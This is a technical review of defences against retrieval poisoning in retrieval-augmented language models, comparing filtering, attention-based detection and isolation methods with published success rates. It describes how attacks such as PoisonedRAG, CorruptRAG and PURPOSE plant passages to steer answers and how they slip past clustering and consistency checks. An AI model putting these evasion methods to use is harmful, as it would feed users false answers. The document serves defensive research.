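# Defences against poisoned retrieval in language models: filtering, detection and isolation compared

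## How poisoned passages reach an answer, and where defences act

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages fetched from a document collection and placed in its prompt. Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) introduced it in 2020 because language models' knowledge stops at the date of their training data and they sometimes state falsehoods fluently. Google's AI Overviews, Microsoft's Bing and Perplexity all rely on it. In an attack called retrieval poisoning, someone who can write to the collection, for instance by editing a Wikipedia article or putting up a web page, plants passages that the system will fetch and that steer what it tells the user.

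Three families of defence act after the system retrieves passages. Filtering removes suspect passages. Detection checks the model's attention or activations (numbers the model computes internally as it processes text) for signs of poison. Isolation has the model answer from each passage separately, then combines the answers.

Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe the usual pipeline. The operator cuts documents into short passages and runs each one through an embedding model, which turns text into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and scores the passages by how close their vectors lie to the question's:

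score(q, p) = sim(f(q), g(p))

Here f and g are the encoders for questions and passages, and sim is a measure such as cosine similarity. Some systems re-rank the best candidates with a slower, more precise model. The k highest-ranked passages, the top-k, then go into the prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from them. The score does not measure whether a passage is true.

In an example adapted from *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a system retrieves ten passages (k = 10) for the question "What is the highest mountain?" Six say Mount Everest, and four discuss mountaineering without answering the question. An attacker who wants the system to say Mount Fuji (the target answer) plants passages that say so. Those passages are poisoned, and every other retrieved passage is benign, whether it helps or not.

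### Two conditions and the first results

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the study that later work usually starts from, sets out two conditions a planted passage must meet. The passage must rank in the top-k for the question (the retrieval condition), and once in the prompt it must lead the model to the target answer (the generation condition). Zou and colleagues built their planted texts from two parts, one for each condition, and also tested each part alone. Texts with only the retrieval part filled the whole top-k but produced the target answer on 3% of questions. Texts with only the false claim made up about half of the retrieved passages and produced the target answer on 69% of questions. Texts with both parts produced it on 97%.

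That last figure, the main result, comes from 100 questions in Natural Questions (NQ), a standard question-answering dataset with a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question, the system retrieved five passages, and Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers. The same attack succeeded on 99% of questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, and on 91% from MS-MARCO, which draws on web pages. The attacker could not read the collection or query either the model or the retriever. The attack was also hard to notice from outside, because planted texts were retrieved for only 0.3% of 1,000 other questions and changed none of the answers.

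PaLM 2 is no longer available, and later reruns give lower numbers. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured 62% on NQ with GPT-4o-mini. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, reused the original planted texts with a different retriever and newer models, and got 79%. Among the ten models that Zhang and colleagues compared, Anthropic's Claude resisted markedly better than the rest, though none was immune.

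### Why the corruption rate matters more than the collection

Five poisoned texts in a collection of 2.7 million can make up most of what the model receives, because it receives only the top five passages. On NQ, 96% of those were poisoned. The share of the top-k that is poisoned, called the corruption rate, predicts the outcome far better than the size of the collection does. When Zou and colleagues moved the NQ questions to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, nearly eight times larger, the attack still succeeded on 95% of them.

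The headline figure therefore describes a model given almost nothing but poisoned passages. Zou and colleagues also fixed the number of poisoned passages in the top five and measured the attack's success at each level. Mohanty and colleagues did the same in July 2026 with a panel of three models (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2), protected by a layered defence whose first layer the planted texts had evaded. Both studies used 100 NQ questions.

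| Poisoned passages in the top 5 | Corruption rate | Attack success, PaLM 2, no defence (2024) | Attack success, three-model panel, partial defence (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 48% | 13% |
| 2 | 40% | 76% | 42% |
| 3 | 60% | 84% | 60% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% | 81% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The models, the form of the planted texts and the defences all differ between the columns, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them. Attack success rises with the corruption rate in both columns and is already far from zero at a rate of one in five.

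A larger collection does help if the added passages contain the right answer. When Zhang and colleagues expanded NQ in this way, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% with a medium expansion and to 3% with a large one. They found that for most questions, the retriever returned only one passage with the correct answer from the original NQ collection, so the planted texts had little to compete with.

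Poisoned passages also displace benign ones, because the top-k has a fixed length. If an attacker gets three Fuji passages into the top ten, three of the original ten drop out. If all three were mountaineering passages, six Everest passages still face three Fuji passages. If all three were Everest passages, the count is three against three, so a corruption rate of 30% has removed the Everest majority. Xiang and colleagues conclude that a system can be made robust from its passages alone only while the useful benign ones outnumber the poisoned ones. Otherwise, even a careful human reader with the same passages could be misled.

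The search index can worsen the effect of poisoning without any action by the attacker. Large collections use approximate search, which sometimes misses passages that an exact search would find. Mohanty and colleagues calculated that when one passage in five is planted, an index tuned purely for speed, which returned only 72% of the true top five, would raise the effective corruption rate from 20% to about 26%.

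### What the attacker knows and controls

Researchers make different assumptions about what the attacker can do, and a defence's results mean little unless those assumptions are stated. They all assume that the attacker can add passages to the collection but cannot change the model or the user's question. Zou and colleagues assumed little more, except that in one variant the attacker also had the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when an operator uses a public retriever. Xiang and colleagues assumed a much stronger attacker, who knows the model's weights, the questions and the defence itself, and can place a fixed number of passages, with any content, at any rank. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence it faces is called an adaptive attack, and it tests a defence much harder than older attacks do.

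Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, also give the attacker full knowledge of the system, but assume that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are poisoned. They argue that filling most of the top results of a web search with planted material, and keeping it there, would take too many resources to be practical. They also assume that the benign passages agree on the correct answer and that at least two of them state it. The limit on poisoned passages is plausible for a web search about mountains, but less so for a company wiki, where a question may match only a handful of documents. The assumption of two correct passages fails for most NQ questions, which retrieve only one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to only one planted text per question.

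Nearly all of this work also makes the simplifying assumption that the attacker knows the question in advance. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, think a more realistic attacker would want to promote a claim, such as that a certain product is worth buying, across many future questions whose wording can't be predicted. They found few attacks of this kind and almost no defences tested against them.

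### Measuring an attack and a defence

The main measure is usually the attack success rate, the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the target answer. It needs to be reported with clean accuracy, the share of correct answers without an attack, and robust accuracy, the same share under attack.

Attack success rate alone is a poor measure of a defence, because a system that refuses every question has a rate of zero. In a hypothetical example, an undefended system answers 80% of questions correctly in normal use (clean accuracy). Under attack, it answers 30% correctly (robust accuracy) and gives the attacker's target answer to 60% (attack success rate). One defence cuts the attack success rate to 4%, but mostly by discarding passages until the model replies "I don't know", so clean accuracy falls to 40% and robust accuracy is 35%. Another defence has an attack success rate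 of 8%, but it is better overall because its clean accuracy is 76% and its robust accuracy is 68%.

The gap appears in real results too. Zhang and colleagues tested RobustRAG, the isolation defence of Xiang and colleagues, on NQ with GPT-4o-mini and nearly all fetched passages poisoned. It halved PoisonedRAG's success from 62% to 31%, but accuracy rose only from 27% to 43%, so about a quarter of the questions got neither the target answer nor the right one. The test is harsh, because RobustRAG was designed for small numbers of poisoned passages, but the shortfall would not have been visible from the attack success rate alone. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, avoid this problem by counting correct answers, target answers and refusals separately.

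Automatic scoring can overstate how often attacks succeed. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the target answer appeared anywhere in the reply. One GPT-4 reply counted even though it named Andrew Lloyd Webber as the real composer of *The Phantom of the Opera* and credited John Williams only "in an alternate universe". When people checked the answers by hand, GPT-4's attack success rate on NQ fell from 97% to 92%. The way researchers test defences is a more serious problem. According to *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), 8 of 21 published evaluations use planted texts that repeat the target question word for word. A defence can exploit this repetition, though an attacker could avoid it. Twelve of the 21 give no false-positive rate (the share of benign passages wrongly flagged) at the threshold the defence actually uses.

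### Early measures and the three families

Researchers first tried defences designed for other attacks on language models, and these did poorly. One was a perplexity check, which flags text that a language model finds improbable. It catches gibberish, but a language model had written the false claims in PoisonedRAG, so they read like ordinary prose. According to Mohanty and colleagues, the check scored 0.25 on NQ and 0.12 on MS-MARCO, where 0.5 is chance, because the planted texts tended to look more normal than the genuine ones.

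Paraphrasing rewords the question before the search, in the hope that planted passages match only the original wording. But embedding search compares meaning, and paraphrasing lowered the attack's success on PaLM 2 only from 97% to 87% on NQ and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. Zhang and colleagues retested paraphrasing and the perplexity check with GPT-4o-mini. The attack succeeded on 62% of questions with no defence, 62% with paraphrasing and 60% with the perplexity check.

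Fetching more passages, which Zou and colleagues call knowledge expansion, has a better rationale, because it lowers the corruption rate. With five planted texts among 50 fetched passages, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. That is still high for a corruption rate of 10%, and an attacker can raise it again by planting more texts. The extra passages also make each answer more expensive, and they help only if they contain the right answer. On NQ they mostly do not, and Zhang and colleagues found most attacks about as effective regardless of the number of passages fetched (k). Pereira and colleagues, who ran 432 configurations with k between 2 and 5, found that a larger k makes it more likely that at least one poisoned passage is retrieved.

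The three families differ most clearly in what they output. In the mountain example, suppose the top ten now holds five passages that support Everest, three that support Fuji and two that are no use. A filter outputs a shorter list of passages, ideally the seven benign ones, and the model then answers as usual. The filter can err by keeping a Fuji passage or by removing an Everest one.

Detection flags a passage or finished answer that looks poisoned. The flag helps the user only if it leads to a new answer without the passage, a refusal or a warning. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) makes a similar distinction between detection and other defences. In practice, the two are often combined. Choudhary and colleagues, for example, measure how much attention each passage received while the model wrote a response, then filter out passages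 that received an abnormal amount.

Isolation has the model answer from each passage separately, then combines the answers. In the simplest form, the model gives Everest for five of the ten passages, Fuji for three, and no answer for two, and a counting rule returns Everest. The system does not have to decide which passages are poisoned, but the honest answers must outnumber the planted ones.

Other defences act earlier, for example by checking where documents come from before they enter the collection, but Xu and colleagues found little coverage of this stage. It is also unclear how well the families of defences work together. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) notes that researchers almost always evaluate defences one at a time, and that one layer may simply remove the inputs another would have caught.

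Filtering and activation-based detection also share the premise that the system can catch poison and remove it before it influences the answer. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) calls this premise fragile against adaptive attackers. Identifying a poisoned passage does not guarantee neutralising it, which means keeping it from shaping what the user receives. This is especially true when the model itself does the identifying, because it can detect that a passage is suspect and still follow it (the monitoring-control gap).

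## Filtering passages before the model answers

A filter does not have the true answer, so it has to rely on traits that planted passages have and benign ones lack. Published filters use three. Planted passages for one question tend to resemble one another, because the same attacker wrote them to support the same claim. They also tend to resemble the question unusually closely, because they have to rank high in the search. Finally, when the model can answer the question correctly without any passages, planted passages contradict its answer. An attacker can avoid each of these traits, so a filter protects only to the extent that avoiding them is difficult.

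### TrustRAG: clustering, then the model's own knowledge

Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, built a filter from two stages that work very differently.

The clustering stage embeds each retrieved passage and splits the passages into two groups with K-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points around a preset number of centres. When an attacker has planted several passages for the question, they usually land together in one tight group, which the stage deletes. A lone planted passage would share its group with benign ones, so deleting that group would discard good evidence. To avoid this, the stage measures how much wording the group's members share, using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts contain in the same order. Copies of one false claim score high. If the score is low, as when a planted passage is paired with a benign one, the stage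 keeps the group.

The conflict-resolution stage works on the remaining passages. The model first writes down what it knows about the question in under 50 words, or states that it doesn't know. It then reads this note alongside the passages and writes a consolidated version, with instructions to leave out passages that are off topic, conflict with the consistent ones, or dictate an answer without context. Finally, it receives the question, the consolidated text and its note, with a warning that the external information may be unreliable, and gives its best answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, the whole process took about twice as long as undefended RAG.

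A passage deleted in the clustering stage can't affect the answer, because no model reads it again. During conflict resolution, a suspect passage is still in a prompt, so safety depends on the model discounting it. If the model doesn't, a false claim can pass into the consolidated text and from there into the answer.

### RAGDefender: estimating how many passages are planted

RAGDefender, the filter in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025), relies on similarity between passages and makes no extra calls to a language model. It estimates how many of the retrieved passages are planted and removes that many.

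For questions that a single passage can answer, the estimate starts with agglomerative clustering, which merges the closest passages step by step until two groups remain. Either group could be the planted one, so the filter uses word counts to choose. It picks the five terms with the highest TF-IDF scores (a weighting that favours words frequent in one passage but rare across the set) and counts the passages that contain more than half of them. With n passages, a smaller group of size n_min and a count of c, the estimate is:

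planted = n_min if c ≤ n/2

planted = n − n_min if c > n/2

A high count means that most passages share the same key words, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that most passages are planted.

Questions that need several documents require a different method, because the benign passages cover different subjects and don't group together. For these questions, the filter computes each passage's mean and median similarity to all the others, then counts the passages for which both figures exceed the overall mean and median.

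Removal works the same way in both cases. If the estimate is m, the filter finds the m(m − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages, which is the number of pairs that m passages form among themselves (and always at least one). Each passage then gets a score:

score = sum, over its pairs on that list, of the squared similarity (a negative similarity keeps its minus sign)

The method removes the m passages with the highest scores. It depends on planted passages being much more similar to one another than benign ones are. Kim and colleagues found this on MS-MARCO, where planted passages had an average cosine similarity of 0.976 to one another, compared with 0.309 for benign ones.

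### FilterRAG: scoring each passage alone

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, score each passage without looking at the others. Their FilterRAG fetches more passages than the main model needs, and a small language model drafts an answer from each one separately. The filter then checks how densely the passage repeats words from the question and the draft:

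density = occurrences in the passage of words that match the question or the draft ÷ number of different words in the passage

Words with similar meanings count as matches. The draft is meant to reveal the target answer, which the filter isn't given in advance. A passage planted to promote Mount Fuji leads the small model to draft "Mount Fuji", and every mention of Fuji then adds to the score.

Suppose a planted passage has 20 words, only 9 of them distinct, and 18 of the 20 match the question or the draft. Its density is the number of matches divided by the number of distinct words, 18 ÷ 9 = 2.0. An encyclopedia passage of 80 words, with 55 distinct words and 11 matches, has a density of 11 ÷ 55 = 0.2. FilterRAG deletes every passage at or above a threshold, so any threshold between these two scores removes the planted passage and keeps the encyclopedia passage. It then passes on the k best-ranked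 passages that remain.

Real scores overlap more than these, and Edemacu and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is hard to set. Too high a threshold lets planted passages through, and too low a threshold removes benign ones. A variant, ML-FilterRAG, replaces the threshold with a small classifier that also uses perplexity, the probability of the draft answer and the raw number of matches. The classifier must be trained on passages already labelled as planted or benign, so it learns the patterns of known attacks.

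### The mountain question with four planted passages, then with one

Suppose an attacker plants four near-identical passages that give Mount Fuji as the answer to the earlier question, "What is the highest mountain?" The top ten passages now include four for Fuji, four for Everest and two about mountaineering.

In TrustRAG, K-means separates the four Fuji passages from the other six. The Fuji group is tight and its wording overlaps heavily, so the clustering stage deletes it, and the model doesn't have to choose between Fuji and Everest. RAGDefender keeps the same six passages. Its smaller group has four members, and if only those four contain most of the key terms, the count is below half of the ten passages, so RAGDefender estimates that four are poisoned. Four passages form six pairs. Each Fuji passage appears in three of them, so with a similarity of 0.97 it scores 3 × 0.97², or about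 2.8. The other passages score zero, so the filter removes the four Fuji passages. FilterRAG gives all four Fuji passages high densities if they repeat the question's words and the name Fuji often enough.

Now suppose the attacker plants only one passage, so the top ten holds one Fuji passage, six on Everest and three on mountaineering. K-means still produces two groups, but the wording inside them varies, so TrustRAG's clustering stage deletes nothing and the Fuji passage goes on to conflict resolution. There, the model's own note and six passages all give "Mount Everest", so the model will probably drop Fuji.

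RAGDefender, by contrast, always deletes at least one passage, because it splits the passages into two groups and the smaller group always has at least one member. Suppose the three mountaineering passages form that group and no more than five passages contain most of the key terms. The estimate is then three, and the three most similar pairs are probably among the Everest passages, which share a subject and an answer. In that case the filter deletes three Everest passages and keeps the Fuji one, which raises the corruption rate from 10% to 14%. FilterRAG works as before, because its score for a passage doesn't depend on how many others there are. It can therefore catch a lone planted passage, but only if that passage repeats itself.

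### Which stage of TrustRAG does the work

Zhou and colleagues tested this by turning off parts of TrustRAG. The table gives attack success rates for PoisonedRAG on NQ with Llama 3.1 8B and five fetched passages. The corruption rate here is the number of planted passages divided by five.

| Planted passages | Corruption rate | No defence | Clustering only | Conflict resolution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
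| 1 | 20% | 73% | 50% | 18% | 9% |
| 2 | 40% | 93% | 2% | 28% | 1% |
| 3 | 60% | 97% | 3% | 36% | 1% |
| 4 | 80% | 98% | 19% | 41% | 1% |
| 5 | 100% | 98% | 6% | 39% | 2% |

When two or more passages are planted, clustering provides most of the protection. Conflict resolution alone leaves attack success between 28% and 41%, even though the model has its own note to compare against and instructions to distrust the passages. With one planted passage, most of the protection comes from conflict resolution instead, which brings attack success down to 18% alone and 9% in the full system. Clustering then catches almost nothing, with an F1 score of about 3 out of 100. This score combines the share of poisoned passages it catches with the share of flagged passages that are poisoned. Clustering still helps, which is surprising given how little it catches.

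When only one passage is planted, the model's own note is the most important part of conflict resolution. Removing the note raises attack success from 9% to 34% and lowers robust accuracy from 82% to 50%.

Zhou and colleagues also tried planted passages with more varied meaning, logic and style. On HotpotQA with Mistral Nemo 12B, five such passages made up 88% of the top five retrieved. Clustering removed virtually all of the near-identical passages but cut the share of varied ones only to 50%. The attack succeeded on 18% of questions with varied passages and 4% with near-identical ones. The researchers conclude that attackers face a trade-off, because passages varied enough to escape clustering are less persuasive to the model in the next stage. The figures support this, but the varied passages still succeeded several times as often.

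### When planted passages are in the majority

The strongest case for deleting text comes from tests in which poisoned passages outnumber benign ones. Kim and colleagues planted 20 passages against 5 benign ones for each NQ question, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the answering model. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 89% of the time. RAGDefender cut that to 2%. The isolation defence RobustRAG left it at 69%, as one would expect when planted passages are the majority. Discern-and-Answer, which trains a model to spot conflicting passages, left it at 24%. With GPT-4o, RAGDefender held the PoisonedRAG attack to a 3% success rate, with a robust accuracy of 73%. RAGDefender also runs on an ordinary processor and took 0.77 seconds per question on average, against 9.6 for RobustRAG.

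These tests favour the filter. The same generator wrote all the planted passages, and each NQ question had one benign passage with the answer and four only loosely related to it, so the benign passages were unlikely to resemble one another.

Kim and colleagues tried to evade their own defence, RAGDefender. On MS-MARCO, with two planted passages for every benign one, they made the planted passages less similar to one another, and the attack succeeded on 15% of questions, compared with 97% undefended. The success rate was 12% when they swapped in synonyms, 8% when they changed sentence structures, and 13% when they mixed strategies. In another test, on NQ, planted passages outnumbered benign ones ten to one and formed several groups, each promoting a different wrong answer. RAGDefender reduced attack success from 99% to 18%. Designers trying to evade their own defence is a weaker test than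 an attempt by someone who wants to break it, but these figures suggest that light rewording alone doesn't defeat the method.

Other conditions weakened the defence more. On HotpotQA with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, attack success was 8% with equal numbers of planted and benign passages and 82% with a hundred planted passages to one benign. Results also depended on the rest of the pipeline. At six planted passages to one benign, Kim and colleagues added RAGDefender to SELF-RAG, a system that trains the model to critique its own retrieval, and attack success on NQ fell from 73% to 5%. In BlendedRAG, which mixes keyword and embedding search, it fell only from 89% to 62% on NQ and from 87% to 78% on MS-MARCO. An operator therefore can't assume the headline figure will hold in a different retrieval system without testing it.

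### A single passage framed as a correction

CorruptRAG, the attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, plants a single passage, so it doesn't create the cluster that TrustRAG's clustering and RAGDefender both rely on. The passage also presents the correct answer as outdated and the target answer as the latest information. This weakens the check against the model's own knowledge, because a model that rejected every passage contradicting its memory would also reject genuine updates.

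In *PURPOSE*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed an attack specifically against conflict resolution. It also plants a single passage. They assumed that a conflict-resolution step looks for contradictions, so they designed the passage to contain as few as possible. It is consistent with the facts a model is likely to know and presents the target answer as a recent development that follows from them. Wang and colleagues had a language model rate how far each planted passage conflicted with known facts, from 0 to 3. On NQ, PURPOSE passages averaged 1.15 and PoisonedRAG passages 2.70.

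Wang and colleagues did not test TrustRAG, but they tested three other conflict-resolution methods between February and April 2026. AstuteRAG is the closest of these to TrustRAG's second stage, because it also has the model write out what it knows and reconcile that with the passages. The table shows attack success on 100 NQ questions with one planted passage and five fetched. An attack counts as successful if the model's answer endorses the target answer or treats both answers as plausible.

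| Answering model | PURPOSE, no defence | PoisonedRAG, AstuteRAG | CorruptRAG, AstuteRAG | PURPOSE, AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 11% | 20% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 8% | 36% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 5% | not tested | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 60% | 3% | 7% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 11%* | 18% | 11% |

The starred figure comes from HotpotQA; on NQ it was 9%.

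AstuteRAG stops an ordinary single planted passage on nearly every question. Against PURPOSE, its protection depends heavily on the answering model. It barely helps Llama 3.3 70B, while GPT-5.2 resists well. GPT-5.2 is also the model on which CorruptRAG, a simpler attack, beat PURPOSE on all three datasets, most clearly on HotpotQA, with 49% against 23%. The CorruptRAG figures come from a reproduction, because Wang and colleagues couldn't get the official code. FaithfulRAG, which compares individual facts from the passages with the model's knowledge, gave GPT-5.2 no protection on NQ, where PURPOSE succeeded on 76% of questions.

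The update framing also worked on questions about fixed facts. Wang and colleagues sorted the questions by whether their answers can change, as with who runs a company. On NQ with AstuteRAG, averaged over the five models, PURPOSE succeeded on 40% of the 43 questions about fixed facts and 34% of the 18 with changeable answers. The groups are small, but there is no sign that fixed facts are safer.

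### Questions the model cannot answer unaided

The benchmarks overstate the performance of any filter that uses the model's own knowledge, because the models can already answer most of the questions. When Zhou and colleagues asked the questions without any passages, Llama 3.1 8B answered 70% correctly on NQ, 75% on MS-MARCO and 38% on HotpotQA, and GPT-4o answered 76%, 80% and 64%.

TrustRAG relies on conflict resolution when there is one planted passage. In that setting, the attack succeeded against Llama on 9% of NQ questions, 11% of MS-MARCO questions and 18% of HotpotQA questions. The rate was highest on HotpotQA, the dataset that Llama's internal knowledge covers least. Knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's rates follow a different order (4%, 8% and 6%), but GPT-4o has more knowledge and lower rates on all three datasets.

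A company's internal documents are a harder case than any of these datasets, because the model's training data may not have covered them. If a user asked for the current limit on travel expenses, the model's note would be "I don't know", and conflict resolution could then only compare the passages with one another. If one benign passage and one planted passage each give a limit, nothing in the procedure favours the benign one. Outdated knowledge is worse than none, because if the limit changed after training and the model's note gives the old figure, the note counts against the correct passage.

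### Honest passages that resemble one another

Filters also delete benign passages, which does harm even when nobody is attacking. Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG's clustering stage with no planted passages present. With the embedding model SimCSE, the stage deleted 15% of the benign passages on NQ, 18% on HotpotQA and 29% on MS-MARCO. Without the check on shared wording, it deleted about half.

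The effect on answers was smaller, since many of the lost passages didn't contain the answer. With the clustering stage alone, accuracy without an attack fell from 71% to 65% for Llama 3.1 8B on NQ and from 82% to 76% for GPT-4o on HotpotQA. Adding conflict resolution raised it to 82% and 84%, both above the undefended system, because the model could fall back on what it had learned in training. That won't help on questions its training didn't cover.

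RAGDefender's loss of benign passages is harder to see in the headline results. In the test with 20 planted and 5 benign passages on NQ, it caught 94% of the planted ones, or about 19. It removes as many passages as it estimates were planted, which averaged 21.4 in this test, so it must also have removed two or three of the five benign ones. Kim and colleagues found that, without an attack, it kept the passage with the correct answer 97% of the time on NQ, and that accuracy fell by 2% with Gemini and not at all with the other models.

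But NQ is a lenient test of this, because it usually supplies only one passage with the answer, and a single passage can't form a cluster. The original mountain example, with six Everest passages, four on mountaineering and no attack, is a harder test. If all six Everest passages contain most of the key terms, the count exceeds half of the ten passages. RAGDefender then treats the larger group as planted, estimates that there are six planted passages and removes the six most similar to one another, which are the ones with the answer. Real collections contain many legitimate near-copies, such as successive versions of a manual or newspaper reports based on one agency story. FilterRAG has a similar weakness with help pages that restate a question and answer it in a short sentence, since these have the high word density it looks for.

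*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter designed to reduce these losses. It applies two tests and deletes a passage only if it fails both. One is a clustering test like TrustRAG's. In the other, a language model extracts the people, things and relations a passage mentions, along with its apparent purpose, and compares them with those from a few documents already verified as correct. Legitimate passages that are near-copies of each other may fail the clustering test but should pass the comparison. The remaining passages then go through a conflict check similar to TrustRAG's.

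An attacker can get past the comparison by planting a single passage, because a lone passage has no cluster. The conflict check is then the only protection. The operator also has to supply verified documents, which is easier for a benchmark than for a search engine that answers questions on any subject.

### TRIS: several checks in sequence

In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) delete a passage if any one of several checks flags it. They reason that a planted passage has to rank well in the search, carry a false claim and look plausible to the model, and that few passages can do all three without being flagged.

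TRIS has three layers. The clustering layer re-embeds the passages with a different model from the retriever's, sorts them into three groups and keeps only the largest. The structural layer deletes any passage whose first 20 words or so nearly repeat the question. The consistency layer has a language model answer the question from memory, then judge each passage separately against that answer. It deletes passages that strongly contradict the answer without evidence of a genuine update, and keeps any the model is unsure about.

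Bin Munir and colleagues tested TRIS with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 50 fetched passages and five planted ones for each of 100 questions per dataset. In the default setup, which calls the consistency layer only when the other two disagree, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 67% to 3% on NQ, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. The structural layer accounts for most of the drop, because the attack's planted passages begin with the question. On NQ, that layer alone cut attack success to 4%, compared with 33% for clustering alone.

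Attackers can get past the structural layer by paraphrasing the question. On NQ, an average of 4.97 of the five planted passages still reached the top 50, and the structural layer removed almost none of them. Attack success was 45% with no defence and 32% with the clustering and structural layers. Adding the consistency layer to every question cut it to 15% and raised robust accuracy from 43% to 61%. It also added 16 to 19 seconds per question, compared with about 0.35 seconds without it. The delay is less frequent in the default setup, which runs the consistency layer only when the other two layers disagree, as they did on 21% of HotpotQA questions.

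In the paraphrasing test, clustering also discarded many benign passages. It removed about 17 of the 50 passages on NQ, and more than 14 of those were benign, since roughly half of the five planted passages survived. The consistency layer deleted benign passages whose wording differed from the model's answer. As a result, adding it to the other two layers increased the success rate of the ordinary attack from 3% to 9% on NQ and from 12% to 31% on HotpotQA.

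Bin Munir and colleagues report other results that count against their design. Embedding the passages with an independent model made no measurable difference under paraphrasing, with attacks succeeding 32% of the time, compared with 33% using the retriever's own embeddings. TRIS also did not beat TrustRAG with its model-based check switched on. Under paraphrasing, on 30 NQ questions, the attack succeeded on 27% with TRIS and 20% with TrustRAG, a difference of two questions. The comparison is uncertain because they describe TrustRAG as ranking passages by a learned trust score, whereas Zhou and colleagues' version clusters passages and needs no training.

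TRIS also depends on fetching many passages. With only five, attacks succeeded 85% to 93% of the time, which Bin Munir and colleagues attribute to K-means being unreliable on so few points. It may matter as much that five planted passages can fill all five places, which makes the largest group the attacker's, and that TRIS passes the unfiltered passages to the model if its layers would delete everything.

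The final test used ten questions about events after the model's training, which it couldn't answer from memory. The consistency layer abstained on all ten, so it removed no passages, benign or planted. The clustering and structural layers removed all 30 planted passages. When the attacker paraphrased the question, though, those two layers let about half of the planted passages through, and on questions like these no later check would catch them.

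## Detecting poison from the model's attention

The filters described so far check a passage's wording, or whether it agrees with what the model learned in training. An attacker can evade the first check by rewording the passage and the second by choosing questions that the training didn't cover. But a planted passage only works if it influences the answer, so attention-based defences look for that influence in the model's calculations as it generates the answer.

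### What attention weights measure

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. To choose the next token, it uses all the tokens before it, but not equally. It scores how relevant each earlier token is at that step and converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, called attention weights. If the word "Fuji" in one passage has a weight of 0.30 and "Everest" in another has 0.02, "Fuji" counts fifteen times as much at that step.

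The model repeats this in many parallel units, called attention heads, in each of its layers. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, so every pair of tokens has 1,024 weights. Choudhary and colleagues, who designed the Attention-Variance Filter, average the weights for each pair to get a table with a row for each token of the answer and a column for each token of the prompt.

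In one example, the question is how many of the six planned central towers of Barcelona's Sagrada Família are complete. The correct answer was five, but a planted passage gave the number as three, and Llama 2 answered three. Tokens from that passage, such as "3" and "6", drew more attention than many benign passages did in total.

Choudhary and colleagues use attention as a proxy for a token's influence on the answer, since the model computes the weights anyway. They don't claim that attention shows what caused the answer. A high weight means that a token entered heavily into the calculation, but the answer might have been the same without it.

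### Why a successful attack should stand out

Suppose the model receives ten passages, nine that support Everest and a planted one that supports Fuji. If all ten had equal influence, the model would answer Everest. If it answers Fuji, the planted passage must have had more than an equal share of influence. The fewer passages an attacker plants, the more influence each one needs. The 2025 preprint of the paper argued from this that no attack can be both highly effective and perfectly hidden, but left a proof to future work.

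The claim that a poisoned passage needs unusual influence to change the answer is hard to dispute when the benign passages agree on the right one. That extra influence has shown up in the attention weights for particular attacks, but their designers weren't trying to hide it. A passage that dominates the answer also isn't necessarily poisoned, since it may be the only one that answers the question.

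To define hiding precisely, Choudhary and colleagues set up a game. A referee picks a question and retrieves passages for it from the clean collection. The attacker writes poisoned passages, up to an agreed share of the top-k, and the referee builds a second set that includes them. The defender then receives the question and both sets, in random order, and has to pick out the poisoned one. Guessing wins half the time, so the measure of success is:

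advantage = |probability that the defender wins − 1/2|

An attack is τ-stealthy if no defender with realistic computing time has an advantage above τ. For a perfectly stealthy attack, τ is 0, so no such defender does better than a coin toss. One defender that wins often shows that an attack isn't stealthy, but a defender that loses proves little, because a better one may exist.

Their own defender picks the set whose attention is spread more unevenly across the passages. In the preprint, which covered two attacks, it was right 83% of the time on average. The version published at the machine learning conference ICML 2026 covers five models and five attacks and gives an average of 78%, an advantage of 0.28. Both averages include only attacks that had already fooled an undefended system. Accuracy also varied widely between settings. In the preprint, it was 99% in some settings with Llama 2 but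 48% in one setting with Mistral 7B on NQ.

The game is also easier than a real filter's job, because an operator never has the clean version of a poisoned set for comparison.

### The Attention-Variance Filter

The filter has to decide from one set of passages, so it compares the passages with each other. It first gives each passage a score, then converts the score to a percentage of the total:

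score(p) = sum of the attention weights from every token of the answer to the α most attended tokens of p

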